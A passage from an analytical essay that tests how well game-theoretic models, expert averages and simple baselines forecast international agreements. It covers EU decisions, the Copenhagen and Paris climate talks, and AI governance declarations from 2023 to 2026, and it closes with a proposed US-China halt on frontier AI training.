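The reply has merit, but Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the meaning of the 90 percent is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. On a 100-point scale, an accurate forecast could mean one within 5 points of the outcome or one within 30.

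Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how badly experts forecast politics, raised other doubts in a 2009 review. He pointed out that a 90 percent hit rate is unimpressive if the forecast is that it won't rain in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. He added that individual experts are easy to beat, since simply averaging forecasts routinely does so.

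Bueno de Mesquita's *Judging Judgment* (2010) answers the first point by listing some of the questions to which the CIA and others applied his model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexing, and whether the Soviet coup would succeed. These are harder to forecast than the weather in Phoenix, but how much harder depends on when the CIA asked them, and it has not released the dates. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, so a forecast from the first morning would be far stronger evidence of the model's skill than one from the third.

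Two questions on the list were about participation: how fully France would take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and whether the two Koreas would gain admission to the United Nations. The overall hit rate combines these with the other questions, so we can't tell from it how accurately the model predicted these two.

The hit rate also lacks a base rate for comparison. If existing policy had continued in 85 percent of cases, always predicting no change would have been right 85 percent of the time, and a 90 percent hit rate would be a small improvement. If it had continued in only 40 percent, a 90 percent hit rate would be very impressive.

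### Tests on European Union decisions

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing several models on the same data. They have done so mainly with European Union decisions, because specialists have estimated each government's position, influence and salience on many issues. Tests in 1994 favoured the expected-utility model. A larger project led by Robert Thomson, covering 162 issues, found in 2006 that rival models did better. In that project, Christopher Achen found that the weighted mean of the governments' positions, which took one line of arithmetic in the five-state example, did about as well as any of the more complex models, or better.

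Bueno de Mesquita accepts this result for the EU as a whole but thinks the EU is a poor test of his models, because its governments often trade favours and seldom threaten one another. He therefore looked separately at issues he expected to be more competitive, including 37 on which the EU had no existing policy and 111 that were new proposals rather than amendments. Thomson also gave him data on nine further issues, the only ones with estimates of resolve, which is the fourth input to the Predictioneer's Game. For all the others, Bueno de Mesquita gave every government a resolve score of 50.

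The table shows each method's average error in points when every government has equal influence.

| Issues | Predictioneer's Game | Expected-utility model | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, with resolve data | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| The same 9, with resolve set at 50 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| 37 with no existing policy | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| 111 new proposals | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
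| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 28.2 |

The top row shows the best result for the Predictioneer's Game, which beat the weighted mean by about three points. Without the resolve data, the model's error more than doubled and the weighted mean was far more accurate. The comparison also covers only nine issues, and resolve is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate in advance, since a government that is ready to compromise has good reason to hide it. Specialists who already know how the bargaining ended can easily say who was flexible, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

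On the larger sets, the model beat the weighted mean by at most 2.5 points, and on the full set its lead disappeared. The lead also depended on giving every government equal influence. Thomson's team had done this only for unanimous decisions and had used an index of voting power for the rest. With the team's weights, the two methods tied on the 37 issues, and on the 111 issues the weighted mean had the lower error, 24.7 compared with 28.0 for the model.

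Bueno de Mesquita puts more stress on median errors, which make his model look better. On the 37 issues, half of its errors were 8.2 points or less, but a few very large ones raised the average to 16.9. He also ran a regression to find which method best explained the outcomes, again with equal influence. The new model did best on the competitive issues and the weighted mean did best on the full set. These results give some support to his view that the model does better where governments really compete, and governments bargaining over AI would be more hostile to one another than EU members are.

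The older model, which has a reputation for 90 percent accuracy, did much worse. It missed by about 30 points on average, and on the three larger sets it was less accurate than the weighted median. Its calculations start from that median, so the simulated rounds of bargaining moved its forecasts further from the truth, on average.

A version of the Nash bargaining solution, tested by Gerald Schneider and colleagues, has done better on the full set. The basic formula picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Bueno de Mesquita reports that the tested version had an average error of 19.5 on the 162 issues. He also compared it with his own model under four voting procedures, and its average error was lower in all four. The basic formula includes each party's outside option, which his models leave out. That ought to help in predicting who would refuse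 to join, but this can't be tested on EU decisions because they generally bind every member.

### Copenhagen

Climate talks are a closer parallel to AI, since governments can refuse to sign. In 2009 they met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Pashley reports in *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* that before the summit, Frans Stokman predicted a weak, voluntary agreement that would slightly deepen the Kyoto pledges and set up a limited fund for adapting to climate change. Bueno de Mesquita predicted that the summit would be a "bust", because governments "don't throw themselves on hand grenades". The summit produced no binding agreement.

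Stokman's forecast is more informative because it identified what would go wrong. Using his Exchange Model, he predicted that two disputes would block a comprehensive deal, one over whether the treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol and the other over whether developing countries would have to make emission cuts that others could verify. Sprinz and colleagues judge that he was right about both.

Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita are two of those colleagues, so this verdict comes partly from the forecasters. Bueno de Mesquita also assessed his own forecast and concluded that the summit failed in the ways his model had indicated. He adds that most people expected the summit to succeed when he was writing, which is plausible because he submitted the manuscript in late summer 2008, more than a year before the summit.

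Two correct forecasts of one summit are still weak evidence. Failure is usually the safer prediction for an ambitious treaty, and anyone who believed that governments never make sacrifices would have made the same prediction without a computer model.

### Paris

The 2015 Paris conference was a better test because it succeeded and the forecasters compared several methods on the same questions. Sprinz and colleagues used 185 documents and interviews with negotiators to estimate where 16 countries and blocs stood on each of 13 scales.

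They fed these estimates into the Predictioneer's Game and two versions of the Exchange Model. The inclusive version let governments trade concessions across all 13 issues, while the restrictive version allowed trades only between related issues, such as those about money. In September 2015 they also asked 104 experts to predict the outcomes directly, and 38 replied. About a third of the respondents were researchers and a quarter were negotiators. Most came from Western Europe, the United States and similar countries.

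The team published all its forecasts in October and November, before the conference opened. After the outcome was known, it reran the models with a common set of influence scores to make the comparison fairer, so the forecasts it graded differ slightly from the published ones. It reports that the main findings are the same with either set of scores.

Grading the forecasts was harder than expected. The team asked 12 independent experts to place the final agreement on the 13 scales. Six did, and their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight issues. The team members then coded the agreement themselves. One negotiator said that delegates spent much of a follow-up meeting in Bonn in May 2016 working out what governments had decided in Paris. Some of the forecasters' errors may therefore reflect the ambiguity of the text.

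| Method | Average error | Issues within 10 points | Issues more than 30 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, restrictive | 18.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, inclusive | 24.4 | 0 | 3 |

This was close to the test Tetlock had wanted, and the simple average was more accurate. It also took much less work, since each expert gave 13 numbers, while the Predictioneer's Game needed as many as 640 estimates of position, salience, resolve and influence.

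A still simpler method, guessing 50 on every issue, would have had an average error of 18.8 points, slightly less than the Predictioneer's Game and about the same as the restrictive Exchange Model. Without the emission goals for 2050 and 2100, for which the data on positions were incomplete, the guess has an error of 15.9, against 17.1 for the restrictive Exchange Model and 18.0 for the Predictioneer's Game. The guess probably benefits from the way the scales were built, with moderate compromises near the middle, but a model that can't beat it has shown little forecasting skill.

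The hit rate in Paris also depends heavily on how a hit is defined. Sprinz and colleagues repeat the claim that the Predictioneer's Game and its predecessor predict outcomes accurately more than 90 percent of the time. In Paris, the Predictioneer's Game came within 10 points of the outcome on 31 percent of the issues, within 20 on 62 percent and within 30 on 85 percent.

One of the two largest errors by the Predictioneer's Game was on climate finance. Its forecast of 55 corresponds to roughly $275 billion a year, but governments agreed only to an unspecified increase above $100 billion, which scores 20. The experts' average forecast was 17. The experts did worst on the goal for 2100. On average they expected something close to a qualitative goal with a roadmap, but the agreement set a goal that the team coded as zero net emissions. The Predictioneer's Game was only five points off on that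 issue.

All the methods underestimated how strict the Paris Agreement would be on two points that matter for AI. Monitoring and compliance scored 70, while the experts' average and the three model forecasts ranged from 43 to 58. The legal force of the emission targets also scored 70, while the forecasts ranged from 45 to 60. This might be a reason not to be too pessimistic about verification. But the agreement monitors pledges that each country sets for itself, which is far less threatening than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

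### What the significance tests show

Sprinz and colleagues compared the methods in pairs, counting the issues on which each came closer to the outcome. The experts' average was closer than the Predictioneer's Game on nine issues and further away on four. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 27 percent of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

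That doesn't mean the model was as good as the experts. With 13 issues, one method has to come closer on at least 11 to pass the usual 5 percent test, and a method with a true 70 percent chance of coming closer on each issue would do that only about one time in five. The issues were also parts of a single negotiation, so they provide less information than 13 separate treaties would.

The only significant result was that the experts' average beat the individual experts on all 13 issues, which is unsurprising because an average can never do worse than its members do on average. If one expert guesses 0, another guesses 100 and the outcome is 50, each is off by 50 and their average is exactly right. If both guess too low, their average misses by the same amount as they do on average. The size of the gap, about six points, is more informative because it shows that some experts were too optimistic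 and others too pessimistic.

An error of 15 to 20 points is far larger than the change that altered state A's decision in the five-state example. None of the 13 scales measured joining, so we can't tell from the Paris forecasts whether any of the methods would have predicted the agreement's members more accurately than its text. Håkon Sælen, a member of the team, told Pashley that there are many good examples of events shifting the mood in the room, but that the models can't capture them.

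### Do game theorists forecast better than other people?

Most people who use game theory to think about an AI treaty will read about the situation and reason about what each side should do, without running a computer model. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested how well this works. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts about six real conflicts. Other participants forecast the same conflicts using unaided judgement, and a third group acted out the parties' roles to see what they would decide.

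The game theorists did better than unaided judgement overall, and the role-players did best. But *Role Play Works* reports almost no advantage for the game theorists in the five conflicts in which the parties interacted. Asked to choose the most likely decision from a list, the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for students using their own judgement and 61 percent for students acting out the conflict. The game theorists' overall lead over unaided judgement must therefore have come mainly from the sixth case.

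In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong argued that parts of the study's design favoured game theory, so even that lead might not be real. He was much more impressed by role-playing, noting that it was more accurate than the other methods in five of the six conflicts and that forecasting studies seldom find such large improvements.

The results held up when Green added more conflicts. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covers eight conflicts, including five from the earlier research.

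| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

The game theorists reasoned about each conflict as they saw fit, so these results do not test the Predictioneer's Game or any other program. They do show that knowing game theory is not enough to forecast well. Role-playing probably succeeded because each person had to respond to what the others actually did, while a lone forecaster has to imagine every response. Researchers could apply it to AI by having people act as the American, Chinese and European negotiators and seeing who signs. It would be harder to reproduce the pressures on a president facing an election, or the secrets each side keeps.

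### Forecasting change

Joining an agreement changes a state's policy, so a forecast that a state will join should at least be more accurate than a forecast that nothing will change. Bueno de Mesquita ran this kind of test on democracy instead of treaties. With only data from 1980, he used the Predictioneer's Game to forecast the level of democracy in about 100 countries, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each year up to 2008. He compared its errors with the errors from assuming that every country would stay as it was in 1980.

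| Years | Average error of the Predictioneer's Game | Average error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

The model clearly did better after 1990, but in the first ten years its average error was twice that of a forecast of "no change". Bueno de Mesquita attributes this to the model predicting the changes too early. Even if he is right, such a forecast would be little help to someone who needs to know whether a treaty will have enough members by 2028.

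The later success would also be more impressive if the forecast had been made in 1980. Bueno de Mesquita ran the test about 30 years later, when he knew that many countries had become democracies after the Cold War. Any method that predicted steady movement towards democracy in undemocratic countries would have beaten a forecast of "no change" in those years.

The Predictioneer's Game contrasts its results with an earlier statistical model by Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie, which used national characteristics such as income and population to predict changes of regime between 1950 and 1970. Their model made 50 errors in 138 cases, predicting 27 changes that didn't happen and missing 23 that did. Predicting no change every time would have produced only 41 errors. The Predictioneer's Game made 8 errors in 98 cases when predicting only whether each country would change between 1980 and 2008, while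 always predicting change would have produced 26. The two tests are too different to compare directly, because Budge and Farlie predicted over five-year periods and The Predictioneer's Game predicted over 28 years.

### Predicting ratification statistically

Statistical models have a great advantage for this subject because they can directly predict whether a country will join. A common approach treats each year in which a country has not yet ratified a treaty as a separate observation. The researcher estimates how the chance of ratifying in a given year varies with factors such as the country's form of government, how many of its neighbours have ratified and how many legislators must approve.

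Suppose a typical country has a 10 percent chance of ratifying a type of treaty each year (all the numbers here are invented). Its chance of ratifying within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If requiring a two-thirds vote halves the yearly chance, the five-year chance falls to 23 percent. If the yearly chance instead doubles because most of the country's neighbours have ratified, the five-year chance rises to 67 percent. These forecasts are probabilities with a deadline, so anyone can grade them with a Brier score once the five years have passed.

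A model that fits past ratifications well may still forecast badly. A proper test estimates the model on some treaties, uses it to predict others and compares the results with the base rate. The record of past treaties is also skewed towards success, because most of them are shallow and all of them reached a finished text. A treaty to halt AI training may never reach that stage.

Bueno de Mesquita makes a related criticism of statistical forecasting in general. He argues that such forecasting works well when the future resembles the past but tends to fail when old patterns break down, which he thinks is especially likely when leaders have a lot to gain or lose. Leaders would have a lot to gain or lose from a limit on frontier AI.

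Statistical models are also fitted mostly to data on ordinary countries, because there are so many of them. A model that correctly predicted what 188 of 190 countries would do about an AI treaty would be 99 percent accurate. But if the two it got wrong were the United States and China, it would have failed to predict whether the treaty could work.

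## Who has joined AI agreements so far, and do the models explain it?

No government has yet had the chance to join a binding agreement limiting frontier AI, so we can't directly test whether the models predict who would join. But governments have accepted or refused more than a dozen weaker texts on AI since 2023, and those decisions allow a rough test.

The table covers promises between states, so it leaves out company promises, such as the White House accord of September 2026, and mixed texts, such as *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the Bletchley summit by ten governments, the European Union and several AI developers. "Yes" means that a government endorsed, signed or voted for the text, or let it pass without a vote. The EU has no vote in the General Assembly and its members decide separately on military questions, so the rows for those texts show what the members did.

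| Text and date | What states undertook | Joined | US | China | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, Feb 2023 | Support responsible military use | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many members |
| Bletchley summit, Nov 2023 | Keep cooperating on frontier risks | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-led declaration on military AI, Nov 2023 | Follow voluntary principles | Almost 60 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Many members |
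| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, Mar 2024 | Nothing binding | Passed without a vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Members yes |
| Seoul summit, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, July 2024 | Nothing binding | Passed without a vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Members yes |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, Sept 2024 | Follow a non-binding blueprint | About 60 countries | Yes | No | Yes | Many members |
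| Council of Europe convention, signature, from Sept 2024 | Not defeat the treaty's purpose | At least 19 countries and the EU | Yes | Not eligible | Yes | Yes |
| The same convention, ratification | Keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The EU only, by Sept 2026 | No | Not eligible | No | Yes |
| UN resolution on military AI, Dec 2024 | Nothing binding | 159 for, 2 against | Yes | Yes | Yes | Members yes |
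| Paris summit, Feb 2025 | Pursue shared priorities and keep talking | 57 countries and the EU | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, Feb 2026 | Follow 20 non-binding principles | 35 of 85 countries | No | No | Yes | Some members |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, Feb 2026 | Nothing binding | 117 for, 2 against | No | Yes | Yes | Most members yes |
| New Delhi summit, Feb 2026 | Take note of voluntary schemes | 89 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
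| World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2026 | Set up the organisation | 29 countries | No | Backed it | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, Nov 2026 | Protect AI supply chains together | 10 countries at first | Yes | No | Yes | Expected to sign |

### What the lists leave out

Published counts of signatories sometimes differ. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the Paris text, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61. The list published with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice. In New Delhi, 86 countries and two organisations endorsed the declaration at first, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Three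 more countries joined within days.

A more serious problem is that many of these signatures weren't separate decisions. The 57 countries on the Paris list include all 27 EU members, which had approved the text together a few days earlier (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). The list therefore reflects closer to 31 decisions than 57.

A state missing from an agreement hasn't always refused to join. China, Brazil and Ireland signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) but not the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ireland had little reason to object, since the EU signed. Hosts also choose whom to invite. The same ten countries and the EU agreed both the testing statement at Bletchley and the leaders' *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International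 Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), so a forecaster who predicted the Seoul list correctly would mostly have been predicting the invitations.

The Council of Europe, which drew up the AI convention in the table, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Wahl counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories after one year in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three later signatures, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania. The treaty takes effect once five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that no one else had done so by September.

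Until this treaty takes effect, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the 11 other countries that helped to draft it can sign. China is not one of them, so we can't infer its preferences from its absence.

### Did the American and Chinese governments hold their dialogue?

The United States and China had already discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

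In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had established the dialogue. He expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But the incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters, adds that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

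Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which was the promised exchange if any high-level conversation counts. If the exchange had to be a formal session of the dialogue, there appears to have been no public report of one by 4 December, though officials may have met privately. Without a rule for what counts, a forecast that the exchange would happen can't be clearly scored as right or wrong.

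The two leaders' understanding on military AI is just as hard to classify, but it counts as a vague endorsement by two governments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

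### Do shallow texts attract more states?

The number of countries that joined each agreement suggests that the models do explain who joins. The Bletchley text, which 28 countries joined, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul, 27 countries planned to work with companies to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement, which 57 countries signed, contains no such thresholds. The New Delhi text, which 89 countries joined, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't mention "safety" (reproduced in full in Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

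But the summits also had different guest lists, and New Delhi might have drawn more signatures than Bletchley whatever the text said. The Council of Europe treaty allows a fairer comparison because the same states face two levels of commitment, signing and ratifying. The EU acts for its 27 members, which leaves 19 other Council of Europe countries and the 11 outside countries that helped to draft the treaty. At least 19 of these 30 countries have signed, and none had ratified by September 2026.

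That is a steep drop, but ratification is slow. The Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime also needed five ratifications, including three by member states, and took 31 months to enter into force. In September, the AI convention had been open for only about 24 months, so it is too early to conclude that the other signatories have refused to ratify.

Mujib Jimoh, a legal scholar whose work Portfolio describes, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". He means that it is binding in form, but governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights by signing, before they have to change their laws. If he is right, signing may leave many governments at least as well off as staying out, while ratifying would add obligations and bring little further credit.

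The EU was the first to ratify, which also fits the theory. It had already passed a more detailed AI Act in 2024, so the treaty required less change from it than from a country with no such law. But the EU's ratification doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. Since the EU acts for its own members, those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, so countries such as Norway and Switzerland may determine whether the treaty takes effect.

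However, some states declined to support even shallow texts. Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña joined the non-binding declaration there. The United States voted against appointing 40 scientists to a panel with no power over anyone, although the General Assembly had created the panel without a vote six months earlier.

These refusals make more sense if governments consider what an agreement could lead to. A panel's findings could support later demands for limits. Portfolio gives a similar reason for caution about the Council of Europe treaty, which would set up a conference of its members once in force. The conference couldn't punish anyone, but it could interpret the treaty and gradually build shared expectations. Most of the models treat an agreement's terms as fixed when a state decides whether to join, but a government that expects the terms to get stricter will refuse some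 agreements that look harmless.

### What refusing governments said

Stated reasons are a check on the models, though a weak one, since governments often have reasons they would rather not give.

| Refusal | Government's stated reason | Reason the models suggest |
|---|---|---|
| China, Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Apparently none | Foreign scrutiny of its developers |
| China, Seoul military summit, 2024 | No specific objection | Unwillingness to restrain its forces first |
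| US, Paris, 2025 | None at first, then a general warning against excessive regulation | Cost to companies that support the president, or to the American lead |
| UK, Paris, 2025 | Too vague on governance and too weak on national security | None obvious, since signing was cheap |
| US and China, A Coruña, 2026 | Little public explanation | Each fears restraint while the other continues |
| US, UN scientific panel, 2026 | The UN was exceeding its mandate | A panel might later help others to restrain the leader |

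The American refusal to sign in Paris fits the models most clearly. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The signatories had named "avoiding market concentration" as a priority, and the companies that would lose most from that are American.

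Under selectorate theory, those companies also matter to the president personally. A year later, the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". In November 2026, Trump stated something like a participation constraint when he said he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

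All this fits the prediction that leaders refuse when joining would lose them support at home, but it is a weak test. A loss of trillions would hurt the country as well as the president's supporters, so a theory that ignored domestic politics would also have predicted the refusal. A better test would be a text that benefits the country and hurts only the people who keep its leader in power, but none of the texts in the table clearly qualifies. Nobody measured how much the Paris text would hurt Trump's coalition before he refused it, and inferring the harm from the refusal would be circular, because any refusal would then fit the theory.

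Britain's refusal to sign is harder for the models to explain. A spokesperson for the prime minister told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in the national interest. The government later complained that the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did not deal adequately with national security. If that was sincere, Britain refused because the agreement offered too little, whereas the models mostly explain refusals by states that think an agreement demands too much. But Britain then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer and doesn't mention national security.

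Reciprocity explains Britain's record better than the content of the declarations does, because Britain usually follows the United States. The two governments made the same choice at all four summits on civilian AI, and both signed the Council of Europe treaty without ratifying it, although the British government denied that it had refused the Paris text to please Washington. Britain broke with the United States twice in February 2026, on the military principles and the UN panel.

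There is too little evidence to judge whether the models explain China's refusals. Outsiders can't see which supporters Xi would have upset by signing the ministers' statement at Seoul, and harm to those supporters is only one of several possible explanations.

### Do likely winners stay out of limits?

The models predict that a state which expects to win a race will be hard to recruit, because its outside option is good. American officials talk as if the United States is in that position. Frudd quotes Bessent saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and Trump saying that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is the administration's term for AI).

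No text in the table limits how far a state may develop AI, so the prediction remains untested for the case that matters most. The military texts come closest to such a limit. China endorsed the first of the three summit texts and refused the next two, while the United States endorsed the first two and refused the third. By February 2026, the two strongest military AI powers were both outside, while the signatories included Britain, Germany, France and South Korea. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, which roughly matches the models' explanation.

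The pattern is weaker than it first appears. The United States was already ahead when it endorsed the earlier texts, so its lead can't explain why its position changed. Between the second and third summits, it got a new president and its relations with European allies worsened. Either change could have led a country with no lead to protect to refuse as well.

Trump and Xi both accepted a restriction on military AI, but their understanding probably demanded very little of them, so it is weak evidence against the prediction. A leading state can accept a limit that doesn't reduce its lead. American policy already required human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In September the Pentagon had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and the Shenzhen talks don't seem to have changed that plan.

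The United States and China have been keener on agreements that strengthen their own positions. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that Russia, Brazil, Serbia and a number of African and Asian countries signed up to the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation in July. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The partners include Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, and Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

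This looks a little like the two camps of Axelrod and Bennett's landscape theory. Yet Russia, China, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Hindusthan Samachar's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact Surges to 91 Nations*. Rivals will sign the same statement of principles but join different clubs when the subject is access to chips.

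### A benchmark that needs no theory

A useful model should beat the simple forecast that each state will do what it did last time. Thirty countries signed the Bletchley text, the Seoul ministers' statement or both, and the Paris list shows which of them signed there too. For the four largest powers (the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union), the record also covers New Delhi. The table compares the forecast that each state repeats its last decision with an even cruder one, that every state always joins.

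| Decisions | Repeat last time: correct | Everyone joins: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 countries at Seoul | 25 | 27 |
| The same 30 at Paris | 21 | 24 |
| Four powers at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

For the four powers, predicting that each would repeat its last decision was no more accurate than tossing a coin. The prediction was right all three times for the EU but only once each for the other three. When a country refuses once and then returns, this rule gets both the refusal and the return wrong.

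The cruder rule did better in every comparison, although it had an advantage in the first two rows because a country had to sign at least one early text to be among the 30. It is also less impressive when scored as a probability forecast. Giving every power a probability of 1 of joining would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 on the 12 decisions, the same as giving 0.5 every time. A constant forecast of 0.75 would have scored 0.19, but choosing exactly that number would have required knowing the results.

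The repeat rule failed in three situations, including a change of government and a change in the text. The United States and Britain both had new leaders by the time of the Paris summit, so a forecaster should have trusted their earlier signatures less. The same two governments refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had a different text. The rule doesn't distinguish a statement about market concentration from one about voluntary measures, and here the models can help.

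The third was a change in the degree of participation. If "last time" means signing the Council of Europe treaty, the rule predicted that at least 19 countries would ratify it, but none had by September 2026. If it means not having ratified the year before, the rule has been right about every signatory except the EU. But this version will be wrong about each country in the year that country ratifies, so it can't forecast ratification.

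Nobody published forecasts of these decisions from any of the formal models, so the table can't include scores for them. Explaining the Paris refusals afterwards with theories about industry profits or the American lead is much easier than predicting them would have been. A fair comparison would require writing down a rule now, such as "the United States refuses any text that mentions market concentration", and applying it to the next summit.

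### Decisions that no government has faced

Almost none of these texts did much to test the models' participation constraints. No state had to stop a training run, admit an inspector or give up a lead, so the signatures can't show how large a sacrifice any government would accept. They also don't show whether states would stay in an agreement under pressure, because a state that regrets endorsing the New Delhi declaration has no need to leave it. Compliance is hard to judge too, because it is unclear what would count as breaking a promise to "take note".

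Endorsements are especially weak evidence because even a government that would refuse a real limit has little reason to withhold them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government willing to ratify a limit on training would endorse 90 percent of summit declarations and an unwilling one would endorse 80 percent. If a forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance that a government is willing, three endorsements raise it to only 14 percent by Bayes' rule. A refusal is stronger evidence, because the unwilling government is twice as likely to refuse. If the government endorsed three declarations and refused one, as the United States has at the four summits, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

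## What would the models forecast for a binding limit on frontier AI?

Searches of preprints turned up no forecast of an AI agreement made with either the expected-utility model or selectorate theory, although a journal may have published one. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that research on the subject had mostly described what governments were doing and seldom tried to explain it. The closest substitute is the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, who treat each country as a single rational player and leave elections to future work. A forecaster therefore has to build a forecast from parts, starting with a specific agreement.

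### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The halt that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is a suitable test case because its terms are unusually precise. The United States and China would head an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with leverage over AI. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would prohibit training another model on that scale.

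Members would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and let inspectors watch how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 16 would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24.

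The agreement would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, in three years a task that now needs 16 chips would need less than one, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Members would use export controls and sanctions to pressure states outside the agreement, and might disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence. The restrictions could last for decades.

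Scher and colleagues expect other countries to follow the two leaders once they understand the danger. They also expect support from governments that don't fear a loss of control but worry about mass unemployment, misuse or military instability. States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

But they admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt. Their plan therefore starts with transparency measures and adds restrictions later. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make leaders act. But a forecaster has to predict what leaders will do, and leaders may not believe the 10 percent estimate or may care more about the next election.

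### A question with a date

The question could be whether, by 31 December 2030, the United States and China will both have signed a legally binding agreement that caps the computation used in AI training and lets each check that the other complies. Any numerical cap would count, even one far above 10^24. A joint statement or an incident hotline would not count.

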